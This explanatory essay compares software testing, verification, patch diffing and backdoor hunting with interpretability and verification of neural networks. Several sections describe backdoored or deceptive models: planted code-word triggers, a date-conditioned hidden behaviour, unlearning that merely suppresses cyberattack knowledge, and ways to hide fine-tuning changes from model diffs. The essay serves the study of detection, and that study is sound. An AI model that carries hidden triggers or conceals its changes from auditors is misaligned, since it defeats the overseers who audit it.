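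The case for neuron coverage rests largely on a comparison with software, where testing more of a program's statements makes finding a fault more likely. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still argues from this comparison. But testers can rely on neuron coverage only if high coverage also goes with better behaviour, and *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives evidence that the link is weak.

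The small network with three features in two dimensions helps explain why. Suppose three neurons each read a different feature. Three test inputs, each containing one of the features, together activate all three neurons, so coverage is 100%. But when two features appear together, the network reads each at half strength, and when all three appear, it reads none of them. Dividing each neuron's activation range into sections would count the half-strength reading as new, but a single weak feature would cover the same section.

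A faulty line of code can cause a failure only if it runs, so tests that never run it will miss the fault. A network's mistakes can come from a combination of neurons even if the tests have activated each of them separately. Neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests activate, may still help find unusual inputs, but a high score seems a weak reason to trust a network.

### Inputs nobody tried

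Even in software, running a line many times doesn't show that it is safe. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes a function that a fuzzer ran 1,910 times without a crash. The function divides by zero if a number supplied by the user is exactly 4,312.

A flaw in the video library FFmpeg survived far more testing. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. It uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". If a frame has 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last slice has that number, and the program then writes outside its memory. Real videos have only a few slices per frame. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that every fuzzer and human reviewer missed the flaw from 2010 until Anthropic's model found it. Automated tests had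 run the faulty line five million times, according to Anthropic figures reported by PiunikaWeb (2026).

Random tests can put an upper bound on how often a program fails. If a fraction p of inputs cause a failure, the chance that N independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/N, so after a million successful tests, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about three inputs in a million fail. The `check` function fails on one input in 4.3 billion, so it easily meets that standard. The estimate also assumes that future inputs resemble the tests, but an attacker will look for inputs that fail.

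The same arithmetic applies to networks. Random sampling would have revealed practically nothing about Jane Street's puzzle network, because almost every input produced 0. Someone who plants a trigger can make it as rare as the exceptions were. Better access to activations helps researchers decide where to look, but ruling out a failure on every untried input requires a proof.

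## Proving a property for every possible input

An analyst can see, without running the `check` function from the fuzzing example, that only one of its 4.3 billion possible inputs, x = 10, makes it fail. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no tool can do this for every question about the behaviour of every program.

### Rice's theorem

The theorem applies to every property of programs that meets two conditions:

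- The property depends only on behaviour. If two programs give the same result on every input, counting "never finishes" as a result, then either both have the property or neither does.
- At least one program has the property and at least one does not.

No algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether its input-output behavior has a given property, if some programs have that property and others don't. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it returns 0 on every input. Whether a program contains a loop is a property of its text, so a tool can check it by reading the code.

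The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish. Suppose a function `halts(p, i)` could decide this. Someone could then write a program that takes another program p, calls `halts(p, p)`, and loops forever if the answer is yes but stops if the answer is no. If this program receives its own code as input, it stops exactly when `halts` predicts that it won't, so `halts` gives the wrong answer for that input.

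Rice showed that a checker for any other property of behaviour would solve this halting problem too. Suppose `has_property(p)` is always right.

1. Take a program that never finishes on any input, and assume it lacks the property. (If it has the property, use the opposite property instead. The same checker works with its answers reversed.)
2. Choose a program q that has the property. The second condition guarantees that there is one.
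3. To find out whether some program a finishes on some input i, write a new program t:

```
t(y):
    run a on i and ignore the result
    return q(y)
```

4. If a finishes on i, then t behaves exactly like q, so t has the property. If a runs forever, then t never finishes on any input, so t lacks the property.
5. Give the code of t to `has_property`, without running it. The answer is yes exactly when a finishes on i.

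Turing's result rules out any method that can do this for every a and i, so `has_property` can't exist.

Fred Cohen, who did some of the first academic research on computer viruses in the 1980s, applied similar reasoning to virus detection. Suppose a detector could recognise every program that spreads by copying itself into others. A programmer could write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector classifies it as harmless, so the detector would be wrong either way.

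Disassemblers face the same limit when they separate code from data. A program might run another program, a, on an input i and then jump to a block of bytes. The processor executes those bytes as instructions only if a finishes, so a disassembler that always classified such bytes correctly would solve the halting problem.

Malware authors don't need such strange programs to evade static analysis. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) replaced constants in a program, such as the destinations of jumps, with calculations that always produce the same number. To work out the number without running the code, a tool would have to solve a hard logic problem. Malware altered this way evaded advanced static detectors, and the researchers concluded that static analysis alone might no longer be enough. Defenders also get some help from theory, since no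 method can perfectly obfuscate every program.

### Proofs that are still possible

Rice's theorem rules out a method that decides a nontrivial behavioral property for every program, but such properties can be proved for many particular programs. Engineers have proved the correctness of the operating-system kernel seL4 and the C compiler CompCert, both of which they designed with proof in mind.

The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A program with M bits of memory and no further input can be in at most 2^M different states, so if it runs for more steps than that, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. An analyst could in principle decide whether it halts by running it that long, but this is impractical because even one kilobyte of memory allows about 10^2466 states.

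The most useful way around the theorem is to let the tool answer "unknown". Patrick and Radhia Cousot set out the standard theory, abstract interpretation, in 1977. The tool replaces exact values with a simpler description that is certain to include them, such as an interval. Here is a small example, in which `table` has 16 entries, numbered 0 to 15:

```c
int lookup(int x) {        /* x is between 0 and 10 */
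    int y = 10 - x;
    int z = x + y;
    return table[z] / (x + 1);
}
```

To add two intervals, the tool adds the lower ends and the upper ends. To subtract the second interval from the first, it subtracts the second's upper end from the first's lower end to get the new lower end, and the second's lower end from the first's upper end to get the new upper end.

| Expression | Interval the tool finds | Values that can occur |
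|---|---|---|
| x | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| x + 1 | 1 to 11 | 1 to 11 |
| y | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| z | 0 to 20 | 10 |

The tool has proved that the function never divides by zero, because the interval for x + 1 doesn't include zero. It also warns that z could be as high as 20, which is beyond the end of the table. This is a false alarm. The value of z is always 10, but the tool doesn't record that y is small whenever x is large.

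Such a tool is sound, which means it never reports an unsafe program as safe. It can also be guaranteed to finish. If a loop keeps adding 1 to a variable, the tool eventually replaces the growing upper limit on the variable's value with infinity so that the analysis can end. In exchange for these guarantees, people have to check false alarms. The static analysis in the hacking-contest comparison produced 130 of them.

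### Verifying neural networks

A fixed network handles each input with a fixed number of operations, so it always finishes. If its inputs are L bits long, there are 2^L of them, and a computer could in principle try them all. Questions about such a network are therefore decidable, but answering them this way can take too long. Trying every ten-token prompt at a billion per second would take about 3 × 10^30 years. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, a 2026 paper on verifying language models, points out that a verifier that sees only outputs must try every prompt in the worst case, because the only failure might be on the last one. Reading the weights doesn't always help either, since cryptographers have shown how to plant backdoors that no feasible inspection can detect.

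Verification can require a lot of computation even for very simple networks. ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) recount in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. This means a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network, but every known method of finding one, or proving that none exists, can take exponential time in the worst case.

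The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. In the puzzle called 3-SAT, the solver has to make each variable true or false so that every clause holds. A typical clause is "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a neuron that computes

f(c − a − b)

outputs 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. A network that adds up one such neuron per clause can output 0 only if the puzzle has a solution. Its inputs might also take values between 0 and 1, so the network needs a second output that adds up

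f(x) − f(2x − 1)

for every variable x. This is zero only if each variable is exactly 0 or 1. Anyone who could quickly determine whether both outputs can be zero together could quickly solve any 3-SAT puzzle.

Practical verifiers start with a version of interval analysis. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1, and a network computes their sum and their difference and adds the two. The result is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but plain interval analysis gives −4 to 4. Better methods keep each value as an expression in the original inputs, so the x₂ terms cancel. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used plain intervals for some intermediate values, the final lower limit moved by about 6 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons and by 792 in one with six layers.

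If the limits are too loose to determine whether the property holds, the verifier picks a neuron whose input could be positive or negative and analyzes the two cases separately. In each case the neuron's output is a linear function of its input, which gives tighter limits. Splitting n such neurons can produce up to 2^n cases.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, compared seven tools on networks that included these:

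| Network | Weights | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifiers for small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Image generators joined to image checkers | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 questions in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. But a network's presence on the list doesn't mean the tools could answer every question about it, and the questions are narrow. For the vision transformers, a tool had to show that the network's label for a photograph stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of its range. Those networks had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of images correctly. The organisers also found counterexamples that worked on one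 computer but not on another because rounding differed.

#### Verification inside GPT-2

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied verification to the attention heads of GPT-2. Earlier researchers had labeled two heads in its first layer as detectors of repeated tokens. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 prompts, allowing every number in the token vectors to change by up to 0.0005. They could prove that one head's main target stayed the same on all 60 prompts, but they could prove this for the other head on only one prompt.

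These proofs cover a very small region. Changes two to four times as large as those covered would still move a token's vector only 3–7% of the way to the nearest vector for a different token, so the region contains no other real text. In later layers, the method estimates part of its error from samples and adds a safety margin, so the results there are not full proofs. For the largest model, which has 355 million weights, the method took about 45 minutes per prompt and certified 41% of the attention targets tested in the second layer.

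### Using explanations to shorten proofs

A verifier has to consider so many cases partly because it has no explanation of how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to use such an explanation to skip most of those cases. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had one attention head, no neurons and about 8,300 weights.

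The head pays about 3.4 times as much attention to each number as to the number one lower, and copies what it attends to. Given 50, 49, 49 and 49, it puts about 53% of its attention on the 50. The order of the numbers hardly matters, so a proof can cover all 16.8 million inputs by checking a much smaller set, each with at most three different numbers, and assuming the worst-case effect of order. The table shows the minimum accuracy that three kinds of proof guarantee, averaged over the models.

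| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the reduced set of inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs lose accuracy because the explanation is incomplete. Some of the weights' behavior looks like noise, and a proof has to assume that this noise always causes the largest possible error. These worst-case errors add up from one component to the next, even though the real errors mostly cancel out. One proof about as long as the last in the table guaranteed only 0.0003% accuracy. Gross and colleagues regard this accumulation of errors as a key obstacle to using the method on larger models.

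The method can also grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it as a test of accuracy and simplicity, since a better explanation should give a stronger guarantee, a shorter proof or both. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used it on networks that combine two rearrangements of four or five items. Its new explanation gave stronger guarantees with shorter proofs than earlier explanations of the same networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) formally proved how ReLU neurons perform clock arithmetic, a step that earlier explanations had left out.

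These are all small networks trained for one task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to build a proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for several layers. In principle this would work for any model with a crosscoder, but the error limit grows when several features affect the same neuron, which superposition would make common.

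### The cost of finding a circuit

Someone still has to find the explanation, which can be as hard as verification. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) works out how hard it is to answer many questions about circuits in networks made only of layers of neurons.

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Can a circuit of at most k neurons reproduce the output on one input? | NP-complete |
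| Can such a circuit reproduce the output on every input? | Probably harder (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Which neurons are strongly active on one set of inputs and weakly active on another? | Easy |
| Which circuit works on one input and includes a neuron it can't do without? | Easy |

The second question is harder than the first because a proposed circuit is harder to check. A researcher can test it on one input by running it once, but testing it on every input is itself a verification problem. The difficulty remains even if the number of layers is limited or a circuit close to the smallest size is acceptable.

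A computer can easily answer the last question by repeated halving. It puts the neurons in a list, and each test removes every neuron up to some point. Removing none leaves the output intact and removing all of them presumably changes it, so at some point in the list, removing one more neuron breaks a working circuit. Halving the range at each step finds such a neuron in about 20 tests for a million neurons. That working circuit may still contain many neurons it doesn't need.

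Many automatic circuit searches remove one component at a time and put it back if the output changes too much. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that this can leave unnecessary components in the circuit. Suppose three components carry the signals x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is always x₂. Removing any one component breaks the circuit, so the search keeps all three, although the first alone would give the same output. The paper also uses a verifier to prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's for every image in a small region. In its tests on image networks, circuits chosen from sample images could stop matching the full network after tiny changes to the images.

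Adolfi and colleagues' results describe the worst case. Training might produce networks that are easier to analyse, but they think the evidence so far is against this. Researchers can still find useful circuits, such as the 200 neurons that reproduce a model's choice of verb, because they test the circuits on limited data and don't have to prove that these circuits are the smallest.

### When undecidability returns

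A language model generates tokens until it produces one that marks the end, and nothing guarantees that it ever will. Developers solve this by setting a maximum length. The problem returns if the model is part of an agent that can run programs and store unlimited data. A user could ask the agent to run a program on a given input and then delete a file. If the agent always follows such instructions, it will delete the file if and only if the program finishes, so no algorithm can predict for every prompt whether the file will be deleted. A real agent has finite memory, but it has far too many possible states for anyone to check them all.

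Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, use Rice's theorem to argue that alignment is undecidable. They assume that a "judge" program can determine whether any output is acceptable for a given input. An AI system counts as aligned if the judge program would accept its output for every input. This property depends only on behaviour, and some programs have it while others don't, so no algorithm can decide it for every AI system. Alfonseca and colleagues made a similar argument in 2021 about whether an AI would harm people. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) also relies on Rice's theorem.

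In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) disputes Alfonseca and colleagues' conclusion. Using a different mathematical framework, Fox finds that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether a machine has a given trait, so it may be possible to decide whether a machine is moral or contained.

A simpler reply is that developers only need to verify the AI system they plan to release, not every possible one, and they can choose a design that makes this easier. Melo and colleagues accept this point and recommend building systems from parts already proved safe. They also want every system to stop after a limited number of steps, which would make its alignment decidable. They suggest aiming for about 2^80 cases instead of 2^1,000,000, but even 2^80 would take 38 million years to check at a billion cases per second. The undecidability argument is correct about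 arbitrary programs, but computing time seems a much more serious obstacle for any particular system.

Melo and colleagues' most practical proposal is to have a judge check each output before release, instead of verifying the model. The system replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless default. This guarantees that every released output is one the judge accepts, so safety depends on how accurately the judge identifies unsafe outputs. If the output is a computer program, the judge faces the same problem as Cohen's virus detector, though it can reject any program that it can't prove safe.

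## Comparing two versions of the same system

Understanding or proving something about a whole program is hard, but analysts sometimes need to know only what has changed since the last version. A software maker may release a security fix with few details of the flaw, but anyone with the old and new binaries can compare them to see what the fix changed. This is called patch diffing. Defenders use it to check a fix and judge how urgently to install it, while attackers use it to learn about flaws that remain on computers without the update. Interpretability researchers similarly compare models before and after further training, which they call model diffing.

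### Matching the functions of two binaries

A byte-by-byte comparison finds too many differences. If a fix adds ten bytes, the code after them moves, and the addresses in calls change throughout the program. Diffing tools therefore match functions in the old version to functions in the new one, then compare each pair.

Suppose a fix adds one length check to a function that stores a user's name in a 64-character space, the last character of which marks the end:

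```c
int set_name(struct user *u, char *text, unsigned int n) {
    if (n > 63)                 /* new */
        return 0;               /* new */
    memcpy(u->name, text, n);
    u->name[n] = 0;
    return 1;
}
```

BinDiff, a widely used tool that Google now distributes as open source, gives each function a signature. According to zynamics' *BinDiff Manual*, the signature consists of the number of blocks in the control-flow graph, the number of edges between them and the number of calls to other functions. In a small program, the matching might go like this:

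| Function | Old signature | New signature | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total_debt` | 5, 7, 0 | 5, 7, 0 | Identical bytes |
| `load_user` | 9, 12, 3 | 9, 12, 3 | No other function has this shape |
| `open_log` | 3, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 1 | `load_user` calls it |
| `close_log` | 3, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 1 | The only one left with this shape |
| `set_name` | 1, 0, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | `load_user` calls it from the same place |

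BinDiff tries the most reliable clues first. `total_debt` makes no calls, so its bytes stay the same even if it moves, and BinDiff can match it by those bytes. The bytes of `load_user` change because the functions it calls have moved, but its shape is unique in both versions, so BinDiff can match it by shape. `open_log` and `close_log` have the same shape, so BinDiff can't distinguish them until it checks which one `load_user` calls. It uses each new match to narrow the options for neighbouring functions, then repeats the process with weaker clues.

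One of the clues doesn't depend on the order of instructions. BinDiff assigns a small prime number to each type of instruction and multiplies together the primes for all the instructions in a function. If `add` is 2, `mov` is 3 and `cmp` is 5, a function with two `mov` instructions, one `add` and one `cmp` gets 3 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 90, however the compiler arranged them.

The analyst then sorts the matched functions by similarity and reads those that score below 1, along with any that have no match. Here, only `set_name` scores below 1. In a real example from the manual, a 2008 fix to a Windows file-sharing driver changed three functions. In one of them, Microsoft replaced ordinary subtraction with calls to a function that prevents the result from going below zero, which shows that the old code's flaw was allowing negative results.

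The similarity score ignores the numbers that instructions act on. If the old version of `set_name` had already contained a check for `n > 64` and the fix changed it to `n > 63`, BinDiff would give the two versions a score of 1. An analyst who looked only at functions that scored below 1 would miss the fix.

Diaphora, another diffing tool, can also compare decompiled code, which is easier to read. *SigmaDiff* (2024) criticises it for relying on simple text matching, since decompilers guess names and expressions, and these guesses may differ between versions. Any diff also becomes much longer if the vendor changed compilers between versions, which brings back the problem of recognising recompiled functions.

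### How quickly a patch reveals the flaw

In 2008, attackers could already find flaws quickly from patches. SANS Internet Storm Center's *The Patch Window is Gone* refers to an earlier talk showing that the time between a patch and the first exploit, an attack that uses the flaw, had fallen to a few days. The article was responding to *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, in which Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues automated part of the work. Their methods generated exploits for five Microsoft programs from patches released through Windows Update.

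Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) called the paper overstated. It argued that the paper had not produced working exploits and had automated only one of many steps, and only in certain cases. This is a fair objection to the paper's title, but it concerns the work that remains after someone has located the flaw. Hackers had been using patches to locate flaws by hand for years.

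AI agents have probably shortened the reading stage greatly. In the comparison by Doria and colleagues, the best models analysed small programs several times faster than the top people. A patch diff should be easier, because the agent starts with a short list of functions and a corrected version of each. But the comparison did not test patches, and a large update can change hundreds of functions for unrelated reasons. Defenders still have good reason to install fixes quickly, because they can't count on a flaw staying secret once the patch is public.

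### Subtracting one set of weights from another

Anthropic compares model diffing to the tools programmers use to review a software update, which show the 50 lines that changed so that programmers don't have to audit a million. Networks are in one respect easier to compare than binaries, because fine-tuning (training an existing model further) normally keeps each weight in the same position. Researchers can therefore skip the matching stage and subtract the old weights from the new ones.

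Nearly every weight may differ between two versions of a model. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after different kinds of training, counting a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, left 6–15% of weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers, left 68.5–96% unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a stricter test and put the unchanged share at 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 36–92% after reinforcement learning.

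Rounding explains much of the gap. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) found that about 99% of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning. But the updates are tiny, and models often use a low-precision 16-bit number format. Near 0.02, neighbouring numbers in this format are about 0.00012 apart, so an update of 0.000003 usually leaves the weight unchanged.

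Even when most weights stay the same, they don't form an unchanged part of the network that researchers can ignore. The changes are spread fairly evenly across nearly all the weight matrices. In one version of Llama 3.1 8B that Mukherjee and colleagues examined, 81.4% of the weights were unchanged, which still leaves about 1.5 billion that changed. Each neuron in this model reads a vector with 4,096 entries. If the changes were scattered at random, the chance that all of a neuron's input weights stayed the same would be

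0.814^4096 ≈ 10^−366

The size of each weight change is not much help either, because small changes add up. If 4,096 weights each move by 0.0001 in the direction that raises a neuron's sum, and each multiplies an activation with a size of about 1, the sum rises by about 0.41.

Researchers can learn more by looking for patterns across a whole matrix. They write the difference between two matrices as

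ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here v is an input pattern, u is the direction the model now adds to its output when that pattern appears, and σ is the size of the effect, so the few largest terms capture the strongest changes. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, used an improved version of the J-lens to translate these output directions into words. They planted hidden behaviours in a small Qwen model, such as bringing up whales whenever the prompt contained a code word. In 11 of 12 settings, a word for the hidden behaviour appeared among the first ten tokens in one of the method's ranked lists. The researchers already knew which word to look for, whereas a real auditor would have to spot it among many unrelated ones.

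### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that describes two models with one list of features. Each feature has a single strength f, but a separate direction for each model:

old activations ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

new activations ≈ f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + …

If b and c are about equally long, both models use the feature. If b is close to zero, the feature seems to be new. This comparison gives researchers something like BinDiff's lists of matched and unmatched functions.

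Early crosscoders labelled some features as new when both models had them, a problem that *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) addresses. The cause was the penalty that keeps most strengths at zero. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model it came from. For each model, training picks the reconstructed strength p that minimises

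(true strength − p)² + 0.4p

where 0.4 is an example of the penalty's weight. The best value is 0.2 below the true strength, or zero if that would be negative. The chat model therefore gets 0.8 and the base model gets 0, so the concept looks new although it was already there. The crosscoder could also split a shared concept into two features, one for each model, at no extra cost.

The corrected version, BatchTopK, drops this penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of text. Training no longer pushes a feature to zero in one model just because it is weak there, and splitting a concept into two features uses up two of that fixed number instead of one.

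A related method learns features only for the difference between two models. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) applied it to a model trained to reason at length, and traced the model's use of words such as "wait" to about 5,600 features, or 2.5% of the total. Removing these features shortened the model's responses, often without reducing accuracy. This behavior also depended heavily on computation the base model already did, so the new features alone would not have explained it fully.

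### Activation differences on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that a much simpler comparison can reveal what a model was fine-tuned on. They ran both the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these average differences into words and used them to steer the fine-tuned model.

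One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. The difference between the two versions translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", even though the web text had nothing to do with cats. When they steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

They tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models, including ones with false beliefs and ones trained on harmful advice. An AI agent tried to work out the purpose of each model's training:

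| Information available to the agent | Found the general purpose | Found most of the details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Conversation only, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

These striking results came from models that were unusually easy to read, because every training example for a given model concerned the same subject, and the model could improve by representing that subject all the time. To check this, Minder and colleagues took the part of each fine-tuned model's activations that carried the difference from the base model and replaced it with the base model's values. The fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their own training data, and two of the three tested got better at predicting ordinary text, as they would if they had overfitted.

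Adding ordinary text to the training data weakened the traces. When half the data was ordinary text, the agents no longer reliably found even the general purpose. Some models also learned the intended false facts less well, but the loss was large in only one. Broad chat training left little or no trace. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise concludes that the training method strongly affects how easily researchers can interpret models with planted behaviours. A method that works on narrow test models may therefore reveal much less about a commercial model trained on many kinds of data.

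### Comparing neurons one by one

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. Fine-tuning seems to reuse neurons that acquired their functions during the original training. If so, an auditor can interpret those neurons by what they meant in the base model, without training a crosscoder first.

凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes an audit of 68 sets of fine-tuning changes. Fifty-eight contained a hidden behaviour, such as a false fact, an assumption about the user's gender or a secret word the model would hint at but never say. The other ten contained none. Claude Opus 5.5 examined each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools, without knowing what the training had been for.

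When Claude could see only the model's outputs, it identified the behaviour in 40% of audits. The rate rose to 61% when it could also steer the model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and to 75% when it could see how the neurons had changed. One model talked about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared, but Claude identified it in all three audits where it could see the neuron changes.

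Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the answers, using descriptions of the training. The three percentages cover only models with something to find, so they don't measure the auditor's false positive rate.

#### Knowledge that training had hidden

Shone and Dunlap also examined unlearning, training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. They tested 23 publicly available models that developers had trained to forget material about cyberattacks. On a test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. But when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

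The neuron comparison helped explain why. Some methods had created something like a backdoor, in which text about cybersecurity triggered a disturbance in the model's calculations. Others let the model compute the answer and then suppressed it in the last layers by strengthening neurons that are active on all text. These neurons became 3 to 50 times stronger, or hundreds of times stronger with one method. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought back some of the suppressed answers.

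In two other cases, the researchers removed a single direction in which unlearning had shifted the activations, and the share of questions with the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. A 2024 experiment by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger had suggested that unlearned facts could survive. According to 凤凰网, they retrained models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts, and accuracy on the others, which were unrelated, recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning. The newer study adds evidence about how unlearning hid the knowledge. This is the strongest practical case for comparing networks internally, because a developer who looked only at test scores would have thought the unlearning had worked.

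### Changes that a comparison can miss

Petrowitsch and colleagues tried to hide changes from each type of comparison. Methods that compare activations or outputs on ordinary text often failed when training had penalised the model for giving the hidden behaviour's words any probability on that text, but comparing weights still worked. Weight comparison failed when the researchers reordered the neurons, which makes the weights look completely different without changing the model's behaviour. An analyst could probably undo a simple reordering by matching neurons first, much as BinDiff matches functions that have moved. Weight comparison also failed when training changed only the matrices that read a layer's input, because the method examines only the matrices that write a layer's output.

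A diff of either kind shows what changed, but not whether the change is harmful. Some functions in a software update change for reasons unrelated to security. Petrowitsch and colleagues had the same problem when they searched for the code words that triggered the behaviours they had planted. Their method ranked a code word just as highly in a control model that had seen it during training but had learned to give normal answers.

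Software is therefore a good precedent for narrowing a search, but a weaker one for deciding what analysts can safely ignore. A function with the same bytes in two binaries behaves the same way if the conditions that apply to matching decompilation hold. Analysts can check those conditions and rule out much of the program with certainty, but they can't rely on BinDiff's similarity score alone.

In a network, researchers have this certainty only for layers before the first change. If a developer freezes the first ten layers during fine-tuning, those layers produce the same activations in both versions when given the same input. In later layers, any activation may differ slightly, even in parts whose weights haven't changed. Researchers have to decide how large a difference is worth investigating, and a difference that is negligible on ordinary text can be large on a prompt they never tried.

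## Searching for a hidden backdoor

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a secret input or condition triggers. Comparing two versions of a system can expose a backdoor only if one version is clean. Often an analyst has no clean version, because the maker put the backdoor in every release or never published the model that the suspect model came from. The analyst then has to search a single system without knowing the trigger.

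### Five cases in shipped software

Investigators reported backdoors in all five of these products after customers or testers had installed them.

| Product | Time in released versions | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| InterBase database (2001) | About 7 years | A developer read newly published source code |
| D-Link routers (2013) | At least 3 years | A researcher read the firmware out of curiosity |
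| Juniper ScreenOS (2015) | Just over 3 years | The company reviewed its own code |
| XZ Utils (2024) | About 5 weeks | A developer investigated slow logins |
| Contec patient monitor (2025) | At least 2 years | An anonymous researcher reported it |

Borland's InterBase had a built-in account with the user name "politically" and the password "correct". Customers could not change the password or delete the account. Schneier (2001), in *Back Door Security Threat in Interbase Teaches Broader Lessons*, explains that Borland kept users' passwords in a database inside InterBase. The program had to check a password before opening any database, including this one, so the engineers wrote one account into the code. CERT Coordination Center's *Borland/Inprise Interbase SQL database server contains backdoor superuser account with known password* (2001) lists ten source files that refer to the account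 and includes a statement dating the problem to 1994, while Greenbaum (2001), in *Backdoor in Borland InterBase*, dates it to 1992. Even after Borland published the source code in July 2000, about six months passed before a German developer noticed the account.

Craig Heffner found the D-Link backdoor by opening a router's web server in IDA. Some function names had survived, including `alpha_auth_check`, which decided whether a visitor could use the settings pages. In simplified form, it did this:

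```c
int alpha_auth_check(struct request *r) {
    if (contains(r->url, "graphic/"))      return OK;
    if (contains(r->url, "public/"))       return OK;
    if (equal(r->browser, FIXED_STRING))   return OK;
    return check_login(r);
}
```

It makes sense for a login check to let anyone load pictures and public pages, but it has no obvious reason to compare the browser's name, sent with each request, with a fixed string. Read backwards, the string contains "edit by 04882 joel backdoor". iTnews' *D-Link routers found to contain backdoors* reports that the string had appeared on a Russian forum in 2010, with no sign that anyone there knew how to use it. Heffner, quoted by Krebs on Security, guessed that other programs on the router needed to change its settings and could not rely on a password that the owner might change. CERT Coordination Center could not establish which company in the supply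 chain had added the backdoor, according to its *D-Link routers authenticate administrative access using specific User-Agent string* (2013).

Freund (2024) found the XZ Utils backdoor through its effects on a running system rather than by reading code. XZ is a compression package used by many Linux systems, some of which load its library into the program that handles remote logins. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund describes noticing that logins used too much processor time and that a memory-checking tool reported errors. A failed login took 0.807 seconds instead of 0.299. Freund, who is not a security researcher, recorded runs with the backdoor active and inactive, found where they diverged, and set breakpoints just before that point. The delay came from injected code that searched tables of function names in memory.

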